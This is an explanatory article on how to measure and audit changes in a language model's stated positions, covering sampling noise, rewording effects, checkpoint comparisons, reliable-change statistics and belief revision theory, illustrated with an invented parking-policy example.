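# Recording and auditing changes in a language model's stated positions

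## Background: what a stated position is and what can change it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Companies offer these models to the public as assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and people ask them for opinions as well as facts. An assistant's answer to the same question can change over several months or within a single conversation. The cause might be new evidence, an update by the company, pressure from the user or chance, and someone who sees only the two answers cannot tell which.

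A model's *stated position* on a proposition is the answer it gives when asked about it using a specified procedure, called the *elicitation*. The answer may support the proposition, oppose it or do neither. The elicitation includes the wording of the question, the form the answer may take, the text that precedes the question and the technical settings. The term "stated position" refers only to the answer, not to anything the model may believe inwardly.

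In an invented example, a researcher asks an assistant on 3 March how strongly it agrees, from 0 to 100, that cities should abolish minimum parking requirements. These are local rules that require builders to provide a set number of parking spaces with each new building. The assistant answers 78 and mentions cheaper housing. On 8 September she puts the same question to the assistant under the same model name. It answers 55 and mentions drivers crowding into neighbouring streets. She keeps only the two answers.

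### What counts as a position

The definition includes how a position was elicited because models answer differently when the elicitation changes. One popular instrument, the Political Compass Test, uses 62 multiple-choice questions to place a respondent on a political map. Earlier work, which *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reviews, found that models' answers flipped when the test forced them to pick one of its options, and changed again under small rewordings. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, asked for judgments in three forms: a probability from 0 to 100, a choice between "oppose", "uncertain" and "support", and a recommendation on a five-step scale. They analysed each form separately because nobody has established how many points of probability equal one step from "uncertain" to "support", so a probability of 55 might correspond to either answer.

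Unlike a position, a factual answer can be checked against something outside the model. The year a city dropped its parking rule is a fact. Whether cities *should* drop theirs depends partly on facts and partly on how much one cares about rents, street space and people who need to drive, so nobody can mark an answer of 78 or 55 as simply wrong. The boundary is not sharp, and many policy questions have a factual core that evidence can settle.

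Refusals need to be recorded separately from opinions. In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) built a software layer around a small language model that declines when the answer is unknown and hedges when it is uncertain. The scoring counts a decline as a gap in coverage because it asserts nothing. If the assistant had declined in September to take sides on the parking question, that change would be worth recording, but scoring it as 50 would attribute to the assistant a neutral opinion it never gave.

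A stated position is different from an action. Economists have long separated stated preferences (what people tell a survey) from revealed preferences (what they choose when choosing means giving something up), and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. Stated positions and actions can shift by different amounts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models, had them debate one another about moral dilemmas and safety, and then questioned them again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a stance. After the debates, GPT-5's stated positions shifted by 54.7% and its actions by 40.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4's stated positions shifted by 24.9% and its actions by 40.0%.

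Part of any such gap comes from how the questions are asked. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the values models state in the abstract match their forced choices in concrete scenarios much more closely when the models can answer neutrally while stating those values. But when they can answer neutrally in the scenarios, many models pick "Depends" or "Equal Preference" throughout, and the correlation falls to around zero or below. So an assistant that rates abolishing parking minimums at 78 might still draft a zoning code that keeps them, and a record of its stated positions would not show this.

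### Whether "belief" is the right word

Many researchers write "belief" for what the definition above calls a position. Murray Shanahan, a philosopher and computer scientist, objected early, arguing in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a simple question-answering system does not, properly speaking, have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explained that he meant this as advice about how to use words, not as a metaphysical claim. A person who wonders whether a pot holds water can walk over and look, but a text-only chatbot cannot, and for Shanahan the word "belief" gets its ordinary meaning from that kind of checking. He thinks the need for caution lessens as systems gain cameras, tools and bodies, so by his account somewhat less caution is needed with assistants that search the web and run code.

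Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go much further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that literal meaning requires certain intentions that models cannot plausibly have. If they are right, the assistant stated nothing about parking on either date. A record could still be worth keeping, because people read the output and act on it as though it meant something.

On the other side, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents have beliefs according to every viable theory that explains belief through dispositions to act or through how well beliefs make sense of behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat the question as open. They point out that training a model to predict text does not settle it, since tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text. They would call something inside a model belief-like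 to the extent that it meets four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the model draws on it in producing its output. A single answer does not meet any of these criteria by itself. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, caution that models may well have degrees of confidence but that the usual experiments may fail to measure them.

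*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports the best recent test of whether a model's degree of belief predicts its answers. Smolin and Wilder gave a range of models 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They inferred a model's degree of belief, a single number, from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. This is decent evidence that "belief" is useful for predicting a model's answers, but every case involved an unknown with two possible values, one of them true, which isn't so for parking policy.

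Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, use "belief" in a purely operational sense, to mean a commitment, grounded in evidence, that a system stores, updates, consults and lets influence its later actions. They say they take no view on whether models believe things as humans do. Their definition suits software agents that keep a store of claims, since an engineer can inspect the store. It fits a plain chat assistant less well, because the assistant may store nothing about parking between March and September. A "stated position" requires only one question, one answer and a description of how somebody asked the question.

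The philosophers leave open the practical question of whose position it is. David Chalmers, in the abstract for his seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes the term "quasi-beliefs" and attributes them to the thread of a particular conversation and its memory, not to the abstract model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, likewise hold that model beliefs depend on context far more than human or animal beliefs do. If a model gives different answers about parking in two conversations, "the model changed its mind about parking" may therefore be a poor description, even when both answers are on file.

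### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". The probabilities depend on the *weights*, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts existing text better. In *fine-tuning*, they adjust them further, often to make the kinds of replies that human raters preferred more likely. Chatting with a model does not change its weights.

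The software then draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. This is called *sampling*, and a setting called *temperature* controls how strongly it favours the more likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the next word is "support" with probability 0.6 and "oppose" with probability 0.4, a temperature of 1 leaves the odds at 60 to 40. At 0.5 they become about 69 to 31, and at 2 about 55 to 45. As the temperature nears zero, the probability of "support" approaches 1. An early draw matters more than a late one because the model continues from what it has already written.

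*Context* is all the text the model receives before it answers. It includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, any documents or search results, and usually a *system prompt*, the standing instructions from the company that runs the service. *Memory* here means notes that the surrounding software saves from one conversation and inserts into the context of another.

A *model identifier* is the name a customer's software uses to call a model. The version it refers to may change over time. According to Anthropic's platform documentation, each identifier from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards refers to one fixed snapshot (a saved version of the model), and the company does not update its weights or configuration. For older models, Anthropic also offered aliases, short names that referred to the newest snapshot. According to its *Models overview*, an alias typically moved to a new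 snapshot within a week of its release. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing the model's name.

### Five places a change can start

Random sampling alone can change a model's answer. If the researcher had asked twice on 3 March, in two fresh conversations, she might have got 78 and then 64. The size of the gap that chance can produce has to be measured, and it varies with the settings. Guo and Cui ran their main comparison at a temperature of 0.6, while Smolin and Wilder ran theirs at 1. Guo and Cui also found that some broad differences between models changed with the sampling method.

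The conversation can also change the model's answer, even when nobody is trying to persuade it. In September, for example, the researcher might first have complained about circling the block for a parking space, or pasted in a study of parking on side streets. The complaint and the study may lower the number equally, but only the study is relevant to whether 55 is the better answer. Grok 4 showed a 27.2% shift on political questions after Geng and colleagues gave it long texts from the opposing side. Search results, tool outputs and messages from other programs also count as part of the conversation here, since they reach the model through its context.

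Stored memory carries an influence from one conversation into the next. Suppose the researcher mentioned in June that she owns a shop whose customers come by car. The software saved a note, and that note was in the context in September. In Cochinescu's design, a stray remark can become hard to reverse. His layer accepts a user's correction to any stored claim that it holds with confidence below 0.75, even if its own document store contradicts the user. It then saves the corrected claim with confidence 0.85, so a later user can't undo the change without support from the document store.

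The configuration around the model (the system prompt, the tools it may use, and the sampling settings) can also change a stated position. A company could add one line to the system prompt asking for balance on local politics, and 78 could become 55 with the weights unchanged. Companies do change system prompts. OpenAI's *Model release notes* for 22 January 2026 record a "Personality System Prompt Update" that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. The stated aim was to change the tone, and the notice is not evidence that any position changed.

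The weights change when a developer fine-tunes a model or replaces it with a new one under the same name. In the parking case, the September assistant might have been trained further on text with more complaints from residents. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* treats fine-tuning as a rough stand-in for the way people's politics shift with new information, and compares training on political text with training on other text. Someone who sees only the assistant's answers may be unable to tell a change of weights from a change of system prompt. Several of the five kinds of change can also happen at once, so the fall of 23 points may have more than one cause.

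### Who would use a record of changes

Li and colleagues argue that users and developers of current systems cannot reliably find out what changed an agent's belief, why it made a claim when it did, or which source or stage of training was responsible. The last question matters mainly to developers. For example, a company that has just fine-tuned a model to write better code wants to know whether the model's answers on housing policy changed as a side effect, and which training run changed them.

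Deployers, the businesses that build products on another company's model, have less information. A planning consultancy whose parking advice changed in September would first ask whether its supplier had changed anything. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for something as basic as the date on which the name "gpt-4o" began to point to a particular snapshot.

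To repeat a measurement, researchers need enough detail about how it was done, and the model must still be available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives 10 August 2026 as the shutdown date for "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest". Anyone who had recorded either model's position in the spring could not query it again under that name in September.

A regulator would presumably care less about parking than about whether anyone at the company decided on the change, and would want evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word. A user who received one recommendation in March and a weaker one in September wants to know whether the case for abolition had weakened or the assistant was responding to something she had told it about herself.

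## Telling a changed position from a noisy answer

The researcher in the parking example has one answer from March and one from September, 23 points apart. Whether 23 points is a lot depends on how far apart two answers can be when the model hasn't changed. Psychologists call the steadiness of a measurement its *reliability*. Lin (2026) applies their definitions to language models in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. A reliable measurement stays steady when a researcher repeats a prompt, rewords it without changing its meaning, or uses several questions to measure one thing. The parking proposition is a single question, so a more useful check there is to change the answer format, for example from a number to a choice between "support" and "oppose". A *reliable change* is a difference between two measurements that is larger than asking an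 unchanged model repeatedly would produce.

### Repeating the same prompt

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models 42 forced-choice questions, ten times each. The questions were about reality, knowledge and human nature, and covered 119 possible positions. Across the repeated runs, the differences between models were reliable, but less clear than on a shorter questionnaire about whether the world is good and safe, where each model's scores varied little from run to run. The amount of noise therefore depends on the questions asked.

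The noise is also uneven within the longer questionnaire. On around half of the positions, all eight models gave the same answer in every run.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 31 models fill in a 68-item workplace questionnaire in the roles of 30 real Lithuanian employees, 20 times over. They measured consistency with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the simulated employees rather than differences between runs. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87, and was at least 0.78, a published figure for people, in 23 of the 31 models. These results are encouraging for simulated surveys but are weaker evidence about a model's own positions, because a model can keep 30 characters distinct across runs and still give varying answers about parking when it has no character to play.

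They also gave every repeat a new random seed so that no software could return a stored copy of an earlier reply. Without this step, the repeats may agree perfectly only because they are copies of the same reply.

### Why temperature zero does not help

The same prompt can produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, because the computed probabilities vary slightly. Computers round at every step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens have nearly equal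 scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from a different word.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, adds that the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch, but the customer can't control whose requests share the batch with hers. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), specially written software can make outputs bit-for-bit identical, but that only helps people who run the model themselves or whose provider has installed the software.

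*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how often outputs differ when the same prompt is repeated exactly at temperature zero. The rate was about a quarter for gpt-4o-mini and under a tenth for llama3.1-8b, both small, older models. Any difference in the text counted, even if it did not change the meaning, so stated positions presumably changed less often. Some newer models do not offer a temperature setting. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports one, and they ran the GPT-5 family at its default temperature.

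Sampling at temperature zero can exaggerate a small change in a model's position or hide a large one, even if the answers are perfectly repeatable. Suppose the probability of "support" falls from 0.51 in March to 0.49 in September. At temperature zero, the model supports abolition every time in March and opposes it every time in September, which looks like a complete reversal. If the probability instead fell from 0.95 to 0.55, the model would support abolition every time in both months. Repeated sampling at an ordinary temperature shows both changes at about their true size.

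### Rewording the question and changing the answer format

Repeating one prompt forty times only shows how a model answers that prompt. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared official and paraphrased versions of the 62 Political Compass items in three languages. Across models and languages, the answers to the two versions correlated at between 0.79 and 0.97. But a correlation doesn't reflect a shift that affects all items equally. If paraphrasing lowered every score by ten points, the correlation would still be 1. The paper also reports that a single model's place on the political map can move substantially with the wording.

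*Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models how strongly they would endorse tweets and news items on a five-point scale. Rewording the prompt and reversing the scale moved the scores by an average of 1.05 points for tweets and 0.81 for news. One point is the distance between "support" and "neutral". Because the wording and the scale changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

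*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Paraphrasing the prompts occasionally flipped smaller models' votes on parliamentary motions, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly stable, and the overall ideological pattern held under every paraphrase. A pattern averaged over many motions can stay the same despite a few flips, but someone tracking a single proposition has no such average to rely on.

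Trivial formatting can also change a model's answers. Lin cites a study in which models' moral judgments varied greatly when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". The form of the answer also affects how extreme a position looks. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), 81% of scores from free-sentence answers were at one end of the scale, against 57% for fixed labels. A researcher who used labels in March and free text in September could therefore record a hardening of views caused entirely by the change of method. Repeating the question may not reveal this problem, because variation between repeated answers to a story was only weakly correlated (0.25) with disagreement between formats. A model can answer consistently in one format and still answer differently in another.

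Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that translating the questionnaire from Lithuanian into English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times the 0.05-point difference between two runs of the same version. Reasoning settings also affected some models' answers. Raising the reasoning effort shifted GPT-5.4's scores by a standardised 0.37, compared with about 0.09 expected from chance alone.

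*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) shows a model a politician's post and elicits the model's stance by three methods: five multiple-choice wordings, a reply to the politician, and a comment on the post. The multiple-choice answers count as a clear signal only if at least four agree and none takes the opposite side. The study discards a case if the three methods produce both support and opposition, or if no two methods produce the same stance. This is sensible for describing a model at one date, but a record of changes should keep such cases and label them. Otherwise, a position that went from steady support to a mixture would disappear from the record when it changed.

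For the parking question, the researcher should choose a handful of wordings and one or two formats in March and reuse exactly those in September. She can then compare the March and September results for each wording. If support falls under three wordings and rises under the fourth, the model's sensitivity to phrasing has changed, and a single average would hide that.

### The Reliable Change Index

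Therapists face a similar problem when a patient's depression score drops by six points and they need to know whether the patient is better or just answered differently that day. In 1991, Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index, which divides the change by the error that the questionnaire introduces. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the index to language models, treating each test question as the patient and repeated answers as the measurements.

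The calculation has three steps. For each version of the model, let *p* be the share of correct answers to a question, SD the spread of *p* over all questions, and *r* the reliability, which Cacioli estimated by repeatedly splitting the answers into random halves and comparing them. The measurement error of a version is

SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*)

The errors of the old and new versions combine into the standard error of the difference:

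S = √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

The index for a question is its change divided by that error:

RCI = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / S

A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme only 5% of the time.

Cacioli applied this to 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics, comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Overall accuracy rose by only 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but 21.3% of the questions changed reliably for Llama and 28.0% for Qwen, in both directions. The Llama share is for the full set of questions and does not agree with Cacioli's counts for a narrower subset.

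For the Llama pair, Cacioli also scored each question the usual way, with one answer per version at temperature zero. This method missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index classed as reliably changed. It flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those (25%) had not changed reliably. Those 83 are about 5% of the roughly 1,570 questions without a reliable change, so the abstract overstates the error when it describes it as wrongly flagging 25% of unchanged items.

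Cacioli tested questions with correct answers, not stated positions, on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), which is small by current standards. The same reasoning applies to stated positions if "share of correct answers" is replaced with "share of answers in support", but the error has to be estimated from the new data.

### The parking example, with ten answers and with forty

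Suppose the researcher had asked for a plain "support" or "oppose" ten times on each date, in a fresh conversation each time, and got 8 answers in support in March and 5 in September. With Cacioli's error for the Llama pair, 0.085, the index is

(0.5 − 0.8) / 0.085 = −3.5

which is well past the threshold. The ordinary calculation for comparing two proportions takes the error from her own answers:

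*z* = (0.5 − 0.8) / √(0.8 × 0.2/10 + 0.5 × 0.5/10) = −0.3 / 0.20 = −1.5

This is below 1.96. The ordinary calculation is the more reliable one. If the model supports abolition with probability 0.65 on both dates, the number of answers supporting it will differ by three or more between two sets of ten about 24% of the time.

The figure of 0.085 is so low because it averages over all 2,000 questions, and the typical question shows no variation. Llama 3 got 906 questions wrong all ten times and 524 right all ten times, which pulls its average error down to 0.058. For a question that a model answers one way 65% of the time, the error with ten answers is √(0.65 × 0.35/10), or about 0.15. The pooled figure is too low for questions like this, and the positions worth tracking are often ones where the answers vary.

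This affects Cacioli's own results. Under the pooled error, any gap of two answers in ten counts as reliable, but an unchanged question at 65% would produce such a gap 48% of the time, so some of the changes that single-shot scoring "missed" were probably noise. Many were not, since the median change among Llama's reliably changed questions was five answers in ten, which passes the ordinary test anywhere on the scale. Cacioli calls the pooled error conservative because computing the error separately by difficulty flagged even more questions. By the arithmetic above, though, it is too lenient for questions in the middle of the range. Cacioli acknowledges that the noise differs from question to question and suggests statistical models that allow for it.

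More answers solve the problem. With forty per date and the same shares, 32 against 20,

*z* = (0.5 − 0.8) / √(0.8 × 0.2/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) = −0.3 / 0.10 = −3.0

and an unchanged model at 65% would produce a gap of twelve or more less than 1% of the time. The range of plausible changes narrows as well. Ten answers per date are compatible with anything from a fall of 70 percentage points to a rise of 10, while forty put the fall somewhere between 10 and 50. So the right entry after ten answers is "change not established". "Unchanged" would be wrong.

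Cacioli recommends at least three answers per question, because three are enough for a reliability of 0.90. That figure measures how well the answers separate easy questions from hard ones across the whole set, so it does not mean that three answers can show whether the model's position on any one question has changed.

Numerical answers can need fewer repeats. If the assistant's scores out of 100 have a standard deviation of 10 on each date, the difference between two single answers has a standard error of about 14, and a drop of 23 is only 1.6 times that. With ten answers per date, the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to about 4.5, and the same drop is about five times as large. All of this assumes that the answers are independent. Lin warns against counting dependent observations as independent, and ten answers from one conversation are dependent because each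 earlier reply is part of the context for the next.

Auditors have to collect enough answers from the March model in March. If they collect only ten, they can't add another thirty after the provider withdraws the model.

### Opinion change that never happened

A pollster who ignored this noise when surveying a simulated panel in two successive months would report changes of opinion that had not happened. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the profiles of real American survey respondents and drew two independent answers per simulated person to each policy question. They counted how often the two answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Real respondents who took the survey twice, ten days apart, switched sides in 8.1% of cases, and some of them had presumably changed their minds. With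 the usual ways of describing a person to the model, Qwen's simulated respondents switched in 14.9 to 18.1% of cases, although nothing had happened to them between the two answers.

Bang and colleagues' own method, which gives each simulated person stable individual leanings and makes the answers less random, lowered Qwen's switching rate to 7.4%. On another model, Gemma, almost every kind of simulated respondent switched less often than people do, with a rate of 0.4% under the new method. A record-keeper has no standard allowance for noise to subtract, so she has to measure the noise for the model and prompt she is using. Bang and colleagues also found that rewording the questions made every type of simulated respondent less reliable, so repeating an identical prompt makes the answers look more reliable than they are.

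### Comparing two checkpoints

In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) tested whether a model's answers stay the same when its provider updates it. They asked three GPT-3.5 checkpoints (dated versions), from June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024, to rate how harmful various claims would be to certain groups. Some prompts asked for a neutral view, and others asked for an answer as a man or as a woman. The models are long out of date, but the test is still useful.

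The test needs no formula for the error. For each claim, it pools the answers from two checkpoints, as though they came from one unchanged model. It then randomly draws two sets of the original sizes from the pool and records the difference between their averages. After 10,000 rounds, the share of random differences at least as large as the real one gives the *p-value*, the probability that an unchanged model would produce a gap at least that large. The test works for both rating scales and yes-or-no answers.

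Many of the ratings changed significantly. Between the first and last checkpoints, ratings of claims about illegal immigration moved by 1.82 points under the neutral prompt. Ratings of control items, harmless statements such as "A circle is round", also moved, by 0.55 points under the neutral prompt and 0.51 when the model answered as a woman. A shift on such statements doesn't reflect a changed position, so the later checkpoint must have used the rating scale a little differently. When the model answered as a woman, its ratings of claims about Black Americans shifted by 0.50 points between the same checkpoints, which is highly significant (*p* below 0.001) but no larger than the control shift. The immigration shift is more than three times the matching control shift, so it is harder to attribute to a different use of the scale.

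The researcher can apply this idea by adding a few questions whose answers should not change. If the results on those questions also fall by 20 points, most of her 23-point drop is not specific to parking.

Neumann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that two GPT-3.5 checkpoints disagreed on 27% of multiple-choice opinion questions. We cannot tell how much of that 27% reflects the update without knowing how often each checkpoint changed its own answers when asked again.

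### Tracking hundreds of questions

A company will want to track its assistant's answers on more topics than parking. If it tracks 200 questions and the model has not changed, about ten will cross the 1.96 threshold by chance in each comparison. With monthly comparisons, that makes about 120 false alarms a year.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% cut-off by the number of tests. Neumann and colleagues used it in another of their experiments, where 20 tests gave a cut-off of 0.0025. With 200 questions, the cut-off is 0.00025, and *z* has to be more than 3.66 from zero instead of 1.96. The result from forty answers per date, −3.0, is therefore no longer significant. The table shows how many answers per date are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, using the standard two-proportion calculation.

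| Fall in support | One question tracked | 200 questions tracked |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | 36 | 93 |
| 80% to 60% | 79 | 203 |
| 80% to 70% | 291 | 751 |

Large shifts can be detected with relatively few samples even across 200 questions, but detecting a ten-point shift takes many samples even for a single question. Holm's method, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė use, is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. A company that only wants a shortlist for human review can tolerate a few false alarms, so it could instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls their expected share among the flagged questions. Lin advises choosing the method before collecting the data. Otherwise it is too easy to look through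 200 questions, pick the three largest shifts and report them as if no others had been tested.

Selecting results because they are extreme can bias a later comparison, even when it is done in good faith. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, of the 187 questions that the old version answered correctly at least eight times in ten, 105 reliably got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes this to regression toward the mean, because questions near the top of the range have little room to rise and some were there by luck. The same thing will happen to a position that someone chose to follow *because* support for it was unusually high in March. A fair test needs answers from both dates that were not used to make that choice, so it is worth collecting eighty answers in March, using forty to choose which questions to follow and keeping the other forty as the baseline.

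Answers to different questions can also shift together. An update that makes an assistant slightly more cautious might lower its support for dozens of proposals at once. Holm's method would remain valid, but the number of flagged questions would be a poor guide to the number of separate changes. In that case it makes more sense to test whether the model as a whole has changed, which a later section covers.

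## Justified revision, drift and inconsistency

Suppose the researcher did collect forty answers on each date, and the fall from 80% to 50% support is reliable. She now knows that the model's stated position changed, but not whether the change was justified. That depends on what caused it and how large a change the reasons warrant.

A *justified revision* is a reliable change that new evidence or a sound argument supports, in both direction and size. For example, the assistant might read a study showing that rents had not fallen in cities without parking minimums, and lower its support by about as much as the study warrants. An *authorised change* is a reliable change that the developer or deployer decided on, whether or not evidence supports it. The company might have told the assistant to be more cautious about local politics, for instance.

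*Drift* is a reliable change over time that neither evidence nor argument supports and that nobody authorised. It includes side effects, such as a loss of support for parking reform after training in coding. Drift can happen over six months or within one conversation.

| | Someone decided on the change | Nobody decided on it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence or argument supports it | Justified and authorised | Justified revision |
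| Nothing supports it | Authorised change | Drift |

A model is *inconsistent* when it holds incompatible positions at the same time, across wordings, users or logically related propositions. Inconsistency is not in the table because it involves no change. An assistant that says on 8 September both that cities should abolish parking minimums and that they should keep them is inconsistent, even if it gave the same two answers in March.

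### Consistency and the AGM theory

The best-known theory of how to change one's mind without contradicting oneself is the AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Huber (2013) explains in *Belief Revision I* that such theories describe how an ideal agent should revise her beliefs when she receives new information.

The agent's beliefs form a set of sentences, which includes everything that follows logically from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the set can change in three ways. *Expansion* adds a sentence and removes nothing. *Contraction* removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. *Revision* adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it. If K is the set and p is the new sentence,

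K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

In words, the agent first removes "not p" and then adds p.

Suppose an assistant believes that the fictional city of Riverton abolished its parking minimums in 2022, and that rents fall within three years in any city that does this. These beliefs imply that rents in Riverton fell by 2025, but the assistant then learns that they did not. It can keep its belief about the repeal or the general rule, but not both, and logic does not determine which. Under the theory, an agent finds the largest sets of its beliefs that avoid the contradiction, selects the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected sets share. If neither option is better, the assistant gives up both beliefs.

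A belief is more worth keeping the greater its *entrenchment*, meaning its usefulness in explaining things and in further inquiry. Laws of nature are usually more entrenched than single facts. Here, though, the rule is a rough generalisation and the repeal is on public record, so the rule should be given up.

Several of the theory's requirements, which logicians call postulates, are useful to an auditor. One is that if a new sentence contradicts none of the agent's existing beliefs, the agent adds it and keeps all of them. News about Riverton's rents gives the assistant no reason to change its position on school uniforms. If that position changed at the same time, something other than the news probably caused it.

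Another postulate requires the agent to accept every new sentence, which is a poor rule for an assistant because users tell it false things. Logicians have proposed an alternative called *credibility-limited revision*, in which the agent accepts only sentences from a credible set and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged. Credibility depends partly on the source. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) found in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that the data researchers use to test edits to a model's knowledge leave the source out. A typical test teaches a model to complete "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and gives no source or context, although the right response depends on whether the sentence is a trusted correction or a stranger's false claim.

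Two agents with the same positions can respond differently to the same news without either being irrational. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. Similarly, two assistants that gave identical answers about parking in March might both be justified in giving different answers in September if they had different reasons for their March answers.

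Some variants of the theory also distinguish learning something new about an unchanged world from learning that the world has changed. If Riverton opened a tram line in June, an assistant that doubted abolition in March and supported it in September could have been right both times.

AGM is a theory of consistency, not truth, so an assistant could obey every AGM postulate and end up with a consistent set of false beliefs. The paper *Belief Revision* calls its approach "postulational" because it proposes abstract principles instead of deriving them from a more concrete theory of knowledge.

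### How far a position should move

In the AGM theory, an agent either believes something or does not, so the theory cannot represent whether confidence should fall a little or a lot. Bayesian updating can, because it uses *credences*, degrees of confidence from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Credences apply only to propositions that are true or false, such as "abolishing parking minimums lowers rents", and "cities should abolish parking minimums" may not be one.

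Suppose a model's credence in that proposition is 0.70, and it then reads a study that found no fall in rents. Suppose also that a study like this would find no fall 20% of the time if abolition does lower rents, and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The result is then three times likelier if the proposition is false, and Bayes' rule gives

new credence = (0.70 × 0.20) / (0.70 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.14 / 0.32 ≈ 0.44

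The calculation is easier in odds. A credence of 0.70 means odds of 7 to 3 in favour. Evidence that is three times as likely if the proposition is false as if it is true multiplies the second number by three. This gives odds of 7 to 9, or a credence of about 0.44.

If the model's credence fell from 0.70 to 0.20 instead, it moved in the right direction but too far, because the evidence supports a fall only to 0.44. A fall to 0.20 would require a result about nine times as likely if the proposition were false as if it were true. Two independent studies as strong as the original would lower the credence to 0.21, so a model that counted one study twice would reach about the same credence.

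The weak point in this calculation is the ratio of three, which reviewers can't take directly from a study. They should therefore agree on a range for it before they see the model's new answer. If the range is two to five, the new credence should lie between 0.54 and 0.32. A fall to 0.35 would be acceptable, but a fall to 0.20 would be too large for any ratio in the range.

The right ratio also depends on what else the model believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. If every raven seen so far was black and the apple was the last unseen object in the world, seeing it proves the claim, but if billions of objects remain unseen, it adds almost no support. In the parking case, a model that expects rents to take ten years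 to respond should give little weight to a three-year study. An auditor needs to ask about these beliefs before concluding that the model under-reacted.

### Movement that anyone could predict

Often there is no single study to weigh. The *reflection principle*, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, provides a check that does not require anyone to estimate the strength of the evidence. An agent's credence today, on the supposition that her credence tomorrow will be *r*, should be *r*:

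P(today)(A | P(tomorrow)(A) = *r*) = *r*

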